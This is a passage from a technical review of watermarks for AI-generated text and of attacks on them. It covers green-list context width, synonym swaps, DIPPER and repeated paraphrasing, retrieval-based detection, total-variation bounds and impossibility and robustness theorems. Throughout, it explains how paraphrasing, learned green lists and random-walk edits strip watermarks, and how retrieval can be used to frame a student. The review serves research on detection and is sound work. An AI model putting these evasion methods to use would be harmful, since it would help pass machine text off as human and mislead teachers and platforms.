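Although h = 0 does best in the table, a small context width makes the watermark easier to learn. Someone who collects enough marked text can work out parts of the green lists without the key by recording which words follow which contexts unusually often. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that mapping every list by brute force would require submitting V^(h+1) tokens to the detector, where *V* is the size of the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 50,000 tokens at h = 0, 2.5 billion at h = 1 and about 3 × 10²³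 at h = 4. Learning only part of the lists takes far fewer tokens and still lets someone avoid green words or write their own text that the detector wrongly attributes to the model.

Another problem is that repeated phrases can inflate the count of green tokens. At h = 1, if "Obama" is green after "Barack", a biography written by a person gains a green token every time it uses the full name. A detector can avoid this by counting each repeated phrase only once. Wider contexts also help, because longer phrases repeat less often.

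A small context width can also distort the writing. With h = 0, the watermark favors the same words in every sentence the model writes, and Aaronson's method keeps choosing the same words. Piet and colleagues tested more than 1,200 combinations of settings on book reports, stories and fake news articles by Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Quality rose with context width up to about three tokens and then leveled off, while resistance to tampering fell. At h = 0, quality was lower and the detector failed to find a mark in more than half of the texts, although the green list remained usable. The team recommended a width of three, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues had suggested two or three.

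The context width that works best for untouched text may not work best for edited text. When Piet and colleagues required quality within 2 percent of the unmarked model's, the green list needed the least text to be detected at a context width of six, with a median of about 60 tokens at low temperatures. By the formula above, swapping a quarter of the tokens at that width would leave 13 percent of the surplus.

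Some designs reduce the damage without narrowing the context. Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a rule that takes in several preceding tokens but uses only one of them, selected by the key, to help decide whether the next token is green. If *h* is 5, changing one token then spoils one later position on average instead of five, so the watermark tolerates swaps about as well as one with *h* = 1. Piet and colleagues tested a related rule, min hash, which runs each preceding token through a keyed hash function and uses the smallest result. At a width of nine, it made the watermarks about three times as resistant to tampering by their measure, but detection needed about 30 percent more text on average across the widths they tried.

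### A fixed list with a guaranteed tolerance

Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023) chose h = 0 in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*. Their Unigram-Watermark splits the vocabulary once and uses the same green list for every token, so swapping one token doesn't change whether any other token counts as green. This allowed them to prove how much a given number of edits can weaken the watermark, even if the attacker knows the list and chooses the most damaging edits.

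For swaps, the argument is short. One swap can turn at most one green token red, so it lowers *g* by at most 1 and *z* by at most

1 / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

In the 200-token example, that is about 0.16 per swap. It takes at least 26 swaps to push the text under the threshold of 4, so the watermark is certain to survive any 25. With h = 1, one swap can spoil two positions, and the guarantee drops to 12 swaps. With h = 4, one swap can spoil five positions, and the guarantee drops to 5 swaps. These numbers are far lower than the limits in the table because they are calculated for an attacker who never wastes a swap, while a spinner without the key wastes most of them.

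The paper's theorem also covers insertions and deletions, but its printed bound understates how much an edit can lower *z*, because the proof omits the factor √(γ(1 − γ)) from the score. With γ = 0.5 and 200 tokens, one swap can lower *z* by 0.14, while the printed bound is only 0.09. The same factor is missing for each context width, so Zhao and colleagues' conclusion still holds that a fixed list is guaranteed to withstand twice as many swaps as a list that depends on one preceding token.

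They also measured what an attacker could do with the list. Software replaced green words with red synonyms from WordNet wherever it found one. With full knowledge of the list, the AUC fell from 1 to 0.84. With a list estimated from 700,000 tokens of the model's output, it fell only to between 0.93 and 0.94. Both attacks badly damaged the text, raising its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the wording, from 45 to about 190. The watermark survived partly because many green words had no red synonym and partly because WordNet is a crude source of substitutes. A current language model could find better ones, so these results probably overstate how well the watermark would survive today if the list leaked. Zhao and colleagues suggest replacing the list from time to time.

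Their evidence on distortion is more favorable than that of Piet and colleagues. Crowd workers rated 100 marked and 100 unmarked texts almost identically, at 3.67 and 3.66 out of 5. But someone rating one text at a time can't notice that a model uses the same half of its vocabulary slightly more often in every text, so the ratings don't show whether a fixed list is acceptable in a product that writes millions of texts.

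### Measured results for synonym swaps

The early experiments broadly agree with the formula. Kirchenbauer and colleagues took 500 marked texts of about 200 tokens, with h = 1 and γ = 0.5, and had T5, a language model from Google, replace randomly chosen words with others that fit the context. Replacing 10 percent of the words lowered the AUC by only 0.01. Replacing 30 percent lowered it much more but also tripled the perplexity. The unedited texts averaged about 160 green tokens, which is a *z* of 8.4. The formula predicts that *z* would fall to 6.8 with 10 percent of the words replaced and to 4.1 with 30 percent. At 30 percent, a detector with a threshold of 4 would miss nearly half of the texts.

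Zhao and colleagues replaced 10, 30 and 50 percent of the words with synonyms in a collection of encyclopedia passages and a collection of answers to questions. The watermark with a fixed list was easier to detect than the one with a one-token context in every test, as the theory predicts. *Less is More* (2024) tested a watermark that marks only some of the tokens. It beat the other methods when 10 percent of the tokens were replaced with synonyms, but not at 30 percent.

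In *Mark My Words*, Piet and colleagues gave each word a fixed chance of being replaced by a synonym, which WordNet or GPT-3.5 suggested. They ranked attacks by how often each one removed the watermark and how much it lowered the text's quality. Paraphrasing by a language model ranked first, followed by translating the text into another language and back, and then by converting it to lowercase. Synonym swapping was not among the most effective attacks, partly because the synonyms suggested in 2023 were poor and sometimes made sentences ungrammatical. Lowercasing probably did well because a capitalized word and its lowercase form are usually different tokens. A detector could undo some of that damage.

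All of these tests used models that are now several generations old, so the starting scores may not apply to today's models. However, the factor (1 − e)^(h+1) doesn't depend on the model, and recent work has encountered it again.

That work mostly concerns watermarks that carry a message, such as a number identifying a user, instead of only showing that a text is watermarked. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) replaced 20 percent of the words with synonyms in texts carrying 32-bit messages. At matched text quality, no method recovered the whole message from more than 6.8 percent of the texts. The paper attributes most of the loss to changed context rather than to the swapped words themselves. The formula gives the same result for wide contexts such as h = 4, where swapping 20 percent of the tokens destroys 20 percent of the surplus directly and another 47 percent through changed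 contexts.

*WeaveMark* (2026) compared a watermark with a context width of h = 2 to several others. It performed best when 10 or 20 percent of the words were replaced with synonyms. At 30 percent and 200 tokens, a competing method with h = 1 recovered 25.9 percent of 12-bit messages, compared with 19.7 percent for WeaveMark. Context width explains only part of that difference, because the competitor also pushed harder toward marked words, which lowered text quality. A watermark can still be detectable when its message can't be recovered, because recovery requires getting all 12 bits right, while a yes-or-no detector can add up weak evidence from the whole text.

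Other recent tests cover heavier rewriting but not synonym swaps. Guo, Smith and Uchendu (2025), in *Signature vs. Substance*, measured an AUC of 0.95 for the green-list watermark on unedited text, 0.80 after a language model paraphrased it, and 0.52, close to chance, after translation into French and back.

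## The paraphrasing experiments of 2023 and the tests that followed

In March 2023, two research teams reported that paraphrasing with a language model could remove much of the evidence for a green-list watermark. In June, the green list's inventors replied that paraphrasing only dilutes the evidence, so a detector can still find the watermark in a long enough text. Much of the apparent conflict between these results comes from the different measures described earlier, and most of it disappears when the results are put on a common scale.

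### One paraphrase with DIPPER

Krishna and colleagues built their own paraphraser because most existing ones worked on single sentences and gave little control over how much they changed. Their model, DIPPER, is based on T5 and has 11 billion parameters. They trained it on novels with more than one English translation, since two translators' versions of a paragraph mean the same thing in different words. For each pair of versions, they shuffled the sentences of one and measured how much the two differed in vocabulary and in word order. They then trained DIPPER on 6.3 million pairs to produce the other version from the shuffled sentences and these two measurements. Users of the trained model set the two values themselves. A lexical setting of 20 changes roughly 20 percent of the words, and a separate setting controls reordering.

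The team tested DIPPER on 300-token continuations of Wikipedia passages and set every detector's threshold to flag 1 percent of human-written texts. Watermark detection fell from 100 to 57.2 percent for text from OpenAI's GPT-2 XL under the heaviest paraphrasing, which combined a lexical setting of 60 with heavy reordering. Without reordering, detection was 97.1, 85.8 and 68.9 percent at lexical settings of 20, 40 and 60. For text from OPT-13B, a larger model from Meta, detection was 52.8 percent under the heaviest paraphrasing.

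The post-hoc detectors did much worse. DetectGPT checks whether a language model assigns a text a higher probability than it assigns slightly altered versions of that text. It detected 70.3 percent of the GPT-2 XL texts before paraphrasing and 4.6 percent after the heaviest rewrite. It detected only 14.3 percent of the OPT-13B texts even before paraphrasing. OpenAI's classifier detected 21.6 percent of the unparaphrased GPT-2 XL texts, and the company withdrew it in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

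The heaviest paraphrases of GPT-2 XL text kept the original meaning 94.3 percent of the time, as measured by the automatic similarity score. Three English teachers and editors also rated 60 paraphrases, and more than 80 percent of their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. But none of those 60 paraphrases used reordering, so the raters did not check the setting that produced the 57.2 percent figure.

### Up to five rounds

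Krishna and colleagues paraphrased each text once, expecting repeated rounds to stray too far from the original meaning. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) tested up to five rounds. A later revision of the paper paraphrases with DIPPER and LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a small chat model from Meta. The researchers had OPT-13B write 1,000 watermarked continuations of news articles, each about 300 tokens long, and compared them with 1,000 human passages at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Crowd workers rated how well a sample of the paraphrases preserved the content. The last two columns of the table show the share of ratings that were 4 or 5 out of 5.

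| Rounds | Watermark detected | Content preserved, DIPPER | Content preserved, LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | n/a | n/a |
| 1 | 80.7% (DIPPER), 54.6% (LLaMA-2) | 70.2% | 91.7% |
| 2 | under 50% | 77.2% | 85.0% |
| 5 | under 20% | 61.4% | 80.0% |

The row for a single round may be the most important. One pass through a small, general-purpose chat model weakened detection about as much as DIPPER's heaviest setting had in the other study, and the raters thought it kept the content well. So a user doesn't need a specialized paraphraser or several rounds to bring detection close to chance at this length.

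The evidence on quality is weaker than the evidence on detection. Each percentage in the last two columns is based on about 60 ratings of 20 passages, so the apparent improvement in DIPPER's second round is probably noise. A rating of 4 also allows minor factual differences, and only about 35 percent of the paraphrases received a 5. A spammer might not mind these errors, but a journalist or a student would have to find and correct them.

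Sadasivan and colleagues also had a language model answer questions about 200 encyclopedia passages. Its accuracy was 97 percent with the original passages and 95.5 percent after five rounds of paraphrasing with DIPPER. This suggests that the main facts survived, but the test had only one question per passage, so it would miss errors elsewhere.

The first round of paraphrasing usually reduces detection the most. In another test, with text from Llama-2-13B, the team used a watermark that takes its random numbers from a long secret sequence instead of from the preceding tokens. Its detection rate fell from 98.8 percent to 53.2 percent after one round, then to 35.6, 32.2, 29.2 and 26.4 percent over the next four. One of OpenAI's older classifiers started lower, at 64.8 percent, but still detected 52.4 percent after five rounds. The researchers suspect that such classifiers had an advantage because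 their training data included human texts like those in the test.

Short texts lost almost everything. For green-list texts of 50 or 100 tokens, detection after repeated paraphrasing was about as good as guessing.

### Fragments that survive a paraphrase

Kirchenbauer and colleagues base their reply on two observations. One is that a person without the key can be sure of removing the watermark only by avoiding every run of tokens from the original. This is hard because names, technical terms and stock phrases tend to survive, and a long word may contain several tokens. In the bridge passage, 6 of the 25 pairs of neighboring words also appear in the paraphrase: "the council", "the old", "old bridge", "bridge on", "on Monday" and "the northern". A green-list watermark with a context width of one would keep its evidence at those six places, about 24 percent of the total.

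The other observation is that even a small surplus of green tokens becomes convincing if the text is long enough. If the share of green tokens is higher than chance by a fraction ε, the expected length needed for detection is

T = z²(1 − γ) / (γε²)

where *z* is the threshold and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. With γ = 0.25 and a threshold of 4, this is 48/ε². A text with twice as many green tokens as chance would produce (ε = 1) needs only 48 tokens. If a paraphrase leaves 24 percent of the surplus, as in the bridge passage, the required length rises to about 830 tokens. Halving the surplus always quadruples the length.

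The AUC figures given earlier, above 0.85 for 200-token texts and above 0.9 for 600-token ones, fit this pattern. They come from tests on LLaMA-7B text that GPT-3.5 and DIPPER had paraphrased.

Fourteen graduate students with writing experience wrote the human rewrites mentioned earlier, in which the detector found the watermark after about 800 tokens on average. The team asked the students to remove the watermark while keeping the meaning and length, and offered $100 gift certificates to the three best.

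The 800-token figure comes from the human study, which used a stronger watermark, with δ = 4 instead of 2. This multiplies the odds of a green token over a red one by about 55, instead of 7.4. The researchers needed the extra strength because Vicuna, the chat model in this study, had less freedom in its word choices. The figure is an average, so some texts need more than 800 tokens, which is about 600 words. Many school essays, and nearly all product reviews and emails, are shorter than that.

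### The three results on one scale

| Study | Tokens | Rewriting | False-positive rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues | 300 | DIPPER once, lightest setting | 1% | 97.1% detected |
| Krishna and colleagues | 300 | DIPPER once, heaviest setting | 1% | 57.2% detected |
| Sadasivan and colleagues | 300 | LLaMA-2 once | 1% | 54.6% detected |
| Sadasivan and colleagues | 300 | Five rounds | 1% | under 20% detected |
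| Kirchenbauer and colleagues | 200 | GPT-3.5 or DIPPER once | all thresholds | AUC above 0.85 |
| Kirchenbauer and colleagues | about 800 | People trying to remove the mark | 0.001% | detected on average |

A rough calculation shows that the 57.2 percent detection rate and the 800-token figure reflect about the same amount of remaining evidence, although the first sounds like failure and the second like survival. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the threshold is a *z* of about 2.33. If 57.2 percent of the paraphrased texts score above it, their average score is about 2.51. A false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 requires a *z* of about 4.27. Because the score grows with the square root of the length, the average text would reach that at 300 × (4.27/2.51)², or about 870 tokens.

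The AUC above 0.85 is also less favorable than it looks. If the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.85 corresponds to a detection rate of only about 20 percent at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The true rate could be higher, because scores probably vary more among paraphrased texts than among unmarked ones.

Five rounds of paraphrasing leave much less evidence of the watermark. A detection rate under 20 percent implies an average score below about 1.5, and reaching a score of 4.27 would take at least 2,500 tokens, or nearly 1,900 words. These conversions don't account for differences between the models and watermark strengths, so they show only that the results are compatible.

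Researchers still disagree about which cases matter most when judging a detector. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend measuring how much text it needs, which suits a platform that can examine long documents. Krishna and colleagues recommend a fixed, low false-positive rate, and consider even 1 percent probably too high in practice. A teacher checking one short essay also needs that low rate, but can't get more text to test.

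Sadasivan and colleagues also argued, partly from a theoretical bound, that detection will get harder as language models improve. Kirchenbauer and colleagues replied that nobody had demonstrated an ideal paraphraser that would remove a watermark completely, and that even GPT-3.5 left traces when it paraphrased text from the much weaker LLaMA-7B.

### Searching the provider's stored outputs

Krishna and colleagues proposed a defense that doesn't need a watermark. The provider stores everything its model generates. When someone submits a suspicious text, the provider searches the stored outputs for the most similar one and flags the text if the similarity exceeds a threshold. A paraphrase should still match because it keeps the meaning.

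The researchers tried two ways of searching. One converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The other, BM25, is a standard search-engine formula that scores texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. In a store of 3,000 answers by GPT-2 XL, BM25 detected 97.8 percent of the most heavily paraphrased ones, compared with 87.7 percent for the search by meaning and 55.8 percent for the watermark, all at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. BM25 probably did better because a paraphraser has to keep many names and unusual terms.

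The researchers then enlarged the store to 15 million outputs. The search detected 97.3 percent of paraphrases in the style of old books and 80.4 percent of those in the style of Wikipedia. It needs about 50 tokens to work well, and found fewer than a quarter of the paraphrases when it had only 20.

Repeated paraphrasing weakens this defense too. Sadasivan and colleagues found that the search still caught nearly all texts after one round of DIPPER but fewer than about 60 percent after five. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, raises the question of whether such misses mean that the text lost its original meaning or that the search failed to match it. The human ratings suggest that lost meaning isn't the whole explanation, because about 30 percent of the ratings for DIPPER were already below 4 after one round, when the search still caught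 nearly all texts.

Searching and watermarking also fail in different situations, so a provider could use both. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that the search did at least as well as the watermark on paraphrases of 1,000-token texts, but the watermark did better when machine-written passages made up only a tenth or a quarter of a longer document. The human-written parts make the document less similar to any stored output, while a watermark detector can score each stretch of text separately.

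The most obvious drawback is privacy. The provider has to keep users' conversations, and even a detector that answers only yes or no could reveal whether someone had asked the model for a particular text. Krishna and colleagues suggest limiting access to trusted users, such as teachers, and capping how many searches they can make. They also argue that European privacy law might let a provider keep text for detection after users delete their chats, but they cite no ruling that supports this.

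The team estimated in 2023 that ChatGPT's 2 billion monthly visits would produce about a trillion tokens, or 5 terabytes, which would fit on a portable hard disk. Accuracy is harder to manage than storage. A larger store contains more texts that happen to resemble one the model didn't write, so the threshold has to rise to keep false positives at 1 percent. When the Wikipedia-style store grew from 1 million to 15 million outputs, detection fell from 90.0 to 80.4 percent. One month of ChatGPT's output in 2023 would have been more than 130 times larger than the biggest store in the test.

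The defense also works only for providers that take part. One company can't search another's store, and a person who runs an open model on their own computer leaves no record with any provider. Watermarks have a similar gap, because people who run an open model can usually leave the watermark out.

A match can also be misleading. If a model has reproduced a famous speech from its training data, the search would attribute the speech to the model. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that someone could frame a student by asking the model to paraphrase the student's essay. The provider would store the paraphrase, and the search would then flag the original. This worked every time in their tests. A student could also trigger a false match by accident, by asking a chatbot to improve their draft and then handing in the original.

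### Newer watermarks and newer models

Later studies compared more designs under the same conditions. In *Watermark under Fire* (2024), Liang, Wang and colleagues built a common test platform, which they have since extended to newer watermarks. In their main comparison, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, wrote conclusions for academic papers. The table shows detection rates for five of the ten methods at a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

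| Watermark | Unedited | Synonym swaps | DIPPER at 20 | DIPPER at 40 | Into French and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list based on preceding tokens | 99.3% | 88.7% | 66.7% | 48.5% | 22.2% |
| Fixed green list | 99.3% | 97.6% | 97.6% | 87.7% | 92.1% |
| Aaronson's keyed sampling | 99.6% | 98.6% | 64.0% | 56.0% | 66.7% |
| SynthID-Text | 99.8% | 91.9% | 65.4% | 49.8% | 23.2% |
| Secret sequence | 99.9% | 99.1% | 90.5% | 73.8% | 97.8% |

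The fixed green list and the secret sequence held up best against DIPPER. Neither depends on the preceding tokens, so attack amplification doesn't affect them. The other three methods did much worse against paraphrasing than against synonym swaps. SynthID-Text, for example, fell to 91.9 percent after the swaps and to 49.8 percent after the heavier paraphrase.

There are reasons to be cautious about the individual percentages. One of the watermarks not shown here did better after the heavier DIPPER setting than after the lighter one, which is hard to explain. The paper's text also describes the secret sequence as more vulnerable to translation than to DIPPER, but its figures show the opposite. Sadasivan and colleagues had found that one LLaMA-2 paraphrase reduced detection of the same kind of watermark to 53.2 percent, far below either DIPPER result here. The advantage of not depending on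 preceding tokens is better supported than any single figure, because it also follows from how the detectors work.

*WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, August 2026) tested a watermark for mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many small networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The researchers trained three secretly chosen experts to favor tokens from a fixed green list. The watermark is part of the model, so it remains if someone steals the model and runs it elsewhere. To check a text, the owner runs it through a copy of the model, finds where the three experts were active and counts the green tokens that follow.

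On 300-token texts, at a false-positive rate of about 1 percent, this method detected 95.3 percent of unedited texts from OLMoE and 91.6 percent from a DeepSeek model. After a single paraphrase by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, the rates fell to 34.9 percent for OLMoE and 57.0 percent for the DeepSeek model. The paraphrases were much closer in meaning to the originals than two separate answers to the same prompt were to each other, scoring 0.63 versus 0.13 on a scale where identical texts score 1.

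These losses are much larger than those of the fixed green list in the previous table. One likely reason is that the three experts are active for only a little over a third of the tokens, so a 300-token text has about 110 tokens to check for evidence. Another is that new words change which experts the model uses, so the detector checks some of the wrong tokens.

te Lintelo and colleagues also checked whether paraphrasing makes innocent text look marked. It didn't, as the detector flagged at most 1.1 percent of paraphrased innocent texts. This matters for people who use a paraphrasing tool on their own writing. In theory, a paraphraser without the key shouldn't favor green words, but the check was still worthwhile. The same detector flagged up to 5.5 percent of innocent texts when the model that wrote them always chose the most likely next token.

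Rewriters tuned against watermarks do more damage than ordinary ones, as Zhao, Zhao and colleagues showed in *The Mark Fades* (2026).

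## What has been proved about the limits of detection

Experiments test a watermark against the rewriters available at the time, and better rewriters may do more damage. Several teams have therefore tried to prove what any detector or rewriter can achieve. Some proved that detection must fail and others that watermarks are robust, but these results don't contradict each other because they rest on different assumptions. None of the robustness theorems covers a thorough paraphrase, and the best-known impossibility theorem allows the rewriter to change the text's meaning.

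### The total variation bound

Suppose people and a language model both produce texts at random, with some probability for every possible text. The total variation distance, or TV, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. It is half the sum, over all possible texts, of the absolute difference between the two probabilities. TV is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and 1 if no text could come from both people and the model.

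TV is also the largest gap between the two sources' probabilities for any group of texts. The texts that a detector flags are one such group, so

detection rate ≤ false-positive rate + TV

Sadasivan and colleagues averaged this limit over all false-positive rates to get a limit on the AUC:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.2, the AUC can't exceed 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives a related formula, ½(1 − TV), for the lowest possible error rate when half of the texts are human.

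| TV | Highest possible AUC | Highest detection rate at 1% false positives | Lowest share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 25% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% | 5.5% |

The detector in the last row, which a school might accept, is possible only if human and AI text overlap by no more than 11 percent.

Even the best detector may fall short of the AUC limit. Suppose AI and human texts differ only in how often they have a certain trait, which appears in 60 percent of AI texts and 40 percent of human texts. TV is then 0.2, which puts the limit at 0.68, but the best possible AUC is 0.60. Sadasivan and colleagues show that a detector can reach the limit for some AI sources.

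The bound is sound, so the dispute is over whether TV shrinks as models improve. The team trained small neural networks on artificial texts of three tokens, for which they could calculate TV exactly, and found that larger networks had a lower TV from the source. They also found that larger versions of GPT-2 came closer to ordinary web text. To make this calculation feasible, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups. Merging words hides differences, so the true TV could be much larger than these estimates. GPT-2 also learned only to imitate web text, while developers train chat models further to give answers that people rate highly, which may move their style away from typical human writing. But someone who wanted to avoid detection could lower TV by training a model to imitate a particular group of writers.

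### When more text helps

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector often has more than one text to judge. Suppose the texts are independent and all come from people or all from the model. As the number of texts grows, the total variation distance between the two possible collections approaches 1, however small the distance for a single text, as long as it isn't zero.

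If 55 percent of AI texts and 45 percent of human texts have the trait, TV is 0.1. A detector then has an AUC of 0.55 with one text and about 0.92 with 100 texts from the same source. Keeping false positives low takes more texts. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, the detector would catch about 38 percent of AI sources with 100 texts from each and about 95 percent with 400.

In the worst case, the number of texts needed grows as 1/TV², so halving TV quadruples it. Chakraborty and colleagues present this as a requirement in every case, but some cases need fewer texts. If one in ten of a model's texts is unmistakably AI-written and the rest are indistinguishable from human writing, TV is 0.1, and 44 texts are enough to detect the model 99 percent of the time with no false positives.

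In their experiments, the AUC of existing post-hoc detectors rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9 as the texts got longer. Giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUC from 0.73 to 0.97. Paraphrasing lowered detection by about 15 percent, but longer texts were still easier to detect than shorter ones. Their estimate that the best possible AUC rises from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for runs of six words is less convincing. It used 500 passages per source, and most six-word runs appear only once in a sample of that size, so two sets of human passages would probably have looked very different from each other too.

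Chakraborty and colleagues' reply applies best to a social media account with hundreds of posts or a website with thousands of pages, if all the text comes from the same source. It applies less well to a single essay, because the sentences depend on each other, so 50 of them carry less evidence than 50 separate texts. Their second theorem covers dependent sentences but requires more of them. Sadasivan and colleagues object that a teacher can't ask a student for several essays per assignment, and that people may edit a bot's posts. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out that the reply also assumes the distributions of human and AI text are known, and a teacher doesn't know them.

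Extra length doesn't always make detection easier either. *Who Wrote This?* notes that the formula for the lowest error doesn't guarantee that the error approaches zero as a text grows. For instance, if a text is a famous poem, everything after the first few lines is predictable and adds no evidence about who typed it.

### Why the bound doesn't rule out watermarks

A watermark is designed to increase TV. In the earlier green-list example, an unmarked text of 200 tokens has about 50 green tokens and a marked one has about 100. For a detector with the key, the TV between the two is above 0.999, so the bound sets almost no limit on its accuracy. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge this.

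The bound also implies that TV is at least the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. For Krishna and colleagues' watermarked GPT-2 XL texts, that minimum is 0.99 before paraphrasing but only 0.56 after the heaviest rewrite.

Even Aaronson's keyed sampling increases the total variation distance, although it leaves each token's probability unchanged on average over all keys. With a given key, the model's choices follow a fixed pattern that the detector can check for.

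Kirchenbauer and colleagues argued that even an unmarked model's text has a high total variation distance (TV) from human text. The model's software computes its "random" numbers from a starting number, the seed, so each seed produces only one text, and a person is extremely unlikely to write any of these texts by chance. Sadasivan and colleagues replied that no efficient detector could use this difference without knowing the seed. A watermark solves that problem because the detector can use the key to work out which choices to expect.

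### What passes through a rewriter

Sadasivan and colleagues also applied their bound to paraphrases of a marked text. The rate at which a detector flags a machine's paraphrases can exceed the rate at which it flags people's paraphrases by at most the TV between the two. They conclude that if a paraphraser writes like people, either it removes the watermark or the detector falsely flags some people's writing.

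That conclusion depends on whether the people had seen the watermarked text. If they expressed the same ideas without seeing it, any flag would be a false positive. But the volunteers who rewrote texts for Kirchenbauer and colleagues worked from the watermarked originals and kept fragments of them, so the detector was right to flag their versions. A machine could imitate those volunteers perfectly and still leave a detectable watermark.

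Detection depends on how much of the original wording reaches the new text. Suppose a rewriter reduces the marked text to notes on its meaning, then writes a new text from the notes alone. If the watermark key only chose between interchangeable words, the notes would be the same for every key, so a text written from them would carry no information about the key. Its words would agree with the key no more often than chance, and the detector would flag the rewrite only at its false-positive rate, even if the rewrite were as long as a book.

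In practice, the watermark key can also affect the text's meaning. If it leads a model to write about a bridge instead of a tunnel, even a perfect rewriter has to mention the bridge. With a fixed green list that includes "bridge", each mention adds a green token, so a little of the watermark could survive. Less would survive if the list depended on the preceding tokens.

Real rewriters also copy fragments, which leave a small surplus of green tokens, and any surplus above zero can add up in a long text. Even translation into French and back, which comes close to writing from notes, leaves some of the watermark. Liang and colleagues still detected 22.2 percent of green-list texts after it, far above the 1 percent expected if nothing had survived.

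Copied fragments may also explain why the first round of paraphrasing usually weakens the watermark more than later rounds do. Phrases that survive one paraphrase would probably survive the next.

### The theorem in *Watermarks in the Sand*

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, asked whether any watermark could withstand every practical attempt to remove it. They call a watermark strong if nobody with limited computing power can remove it without making the text significantly worse. A weak watermark only has to withstand certain changes, such as a limited number of edits. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

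1. The attacker can judge whether a changed text answers the original prompt at least as well as the marked one.
2. The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and a series of such changes can lead from any good answer to any other.

Under these assumptions, enough changes turn the marked text into a nearly random choice from all the answers that are good enough. The attacker never used the key, so the final text is no more related to it than unmarked text would be. A detector flags it only at its false-positive rate, which must be low for the detector to be useful.

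If the detector has a false-positive rate of 10 percent, the simpler version of the theorem gives a success rate of about 45 percent. That version assumes only that small changes connect answers of at least median quality, so it leaves out about half of the starting texts. A fuller version extends that assumption to lower-quality answers, and its success rate approaches 90 percent, the highest possible with that detector.

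The first assumption depends on checking a text being no harder than writing it. That is plausible for a short news item. In a long report, the judge would also have to catch cases where page 9 now contradicts page 2 or a changed dosage is wrong, and missed errors could build up over thousands of changes. Zhang and colleagues expected the assumption to become more realistic as models improve, and today's models are much better judges than those of 2023.

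The second assumption fails if a prompt has only one correct answer, but then the answer can't carry a watermark either. In a long text, small changes may not connect all the good versions. For example, changing the culprit in a detective story requires matching changes in many chapters, and every half-changed version is worse than the original. This hardly protects a token watermark, because the same story can be worded in many ways, but it could protect a watermark in the plot.

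The attacker's work also grows faster than the text. If each change affects one random place, reaching every place takes about 1,200 changes on average when there are 200 places and about 7,500 when there are 1,000. The attacker also has to judge the quality of the whole text for each change. The theorem's limit on the number of changes depends on how quickly they mix the possible answers, and the theorem doesn't give that speed for real text.

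Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on 200-token news texts from Llama-2-7B. The average detection score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green list, from 8.2 to 1.5 for the fixed list and from 3.5 to 0.7 for the secret sequence. GPT-4 preferred the original texts only slightly over the altered ones. Removal was incomplete, since an average score of 1.6 suggests that a detector with a 1 percent false-positive rate would still flag roughly a quarter of the green-list texts. The team expected further changes to weaken the watermark more.

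The theorem requires the new text to be as good as the old one, but not to have the same meaning. That may be enough for a student who will accept any essay that would earn the same grade, but not for someone who wants to republish a particular news report and needs to keep its facts. Suppose the definition of quality also requires keeping the meaning. If a series of small changes can still turn any faithful rewording into any other, then by the same argument the final text retains only the part of the watermark that lies in its meaning, which is close to nothing for a token watermark.

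### Codes that withstand random errors

The theorem does not rule out weak watermarks, and some of these have guarantees. In *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Christ and Gunn (2024) based their watermark on error-correcting codes, which add structure to a message so that a receiver can recover it when some of the bits are wrong. In a pseudorandom code, only someone with the key can detect this structure, and the coded messages look like random bits to everyone else.

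In a simplified example, the key is a secret list of groups of three positions, and the bits in each group of a coded message always add up to an even number. Random bits pass each check half the time. If errors flip 10 percent of the bits in a coded message, about 76 percent of the checks still pass. With 25 percent flipped, about 56 percent pass. In 1,000 checks, that is about 562 passes instead of the 500 expected from random bits, a difference of about four standard deviations. With half of the bits flipped, the checks pass only as often as they do for random bits, so they can't detect the watermark.

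The software watermarks a text by replacing the random numbers that normally determine the model's choices with a coded message. The words then agree with the code more often than they would by chance, and the detector treats the text as a damaged copy of the message. The secret-sequence watermark is similar but reuses its sequences, which can make a model favor the same first word in many answers. A pseudorandom code instead gives each answer a new message with the same hidden structure. Without the key, no efficient test can distinguish the marked answers from ordinary ones, even after seeing many of them, so the watermark causes no measurable loss of quality. This guarantee depends on the unproved assumption that certain problems are hard, such as finding a hidden pattern in noisy data.

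For text, Christ and Gunn prove that the watermark survives cropping, random substitutions at any constant rate below one half, and random deletions at any constant rate below 100 percent, provided the remaining text is long enough. The required length can be very large. In the simplified example, groups of ten would be harder for an outsider to discover than groups of three, but with 25 percent of the bits flipped, the detector would need about 17 million checks to reach four standard deviations. Predictable words increase that number because they count as errors even before anyone edits the text.

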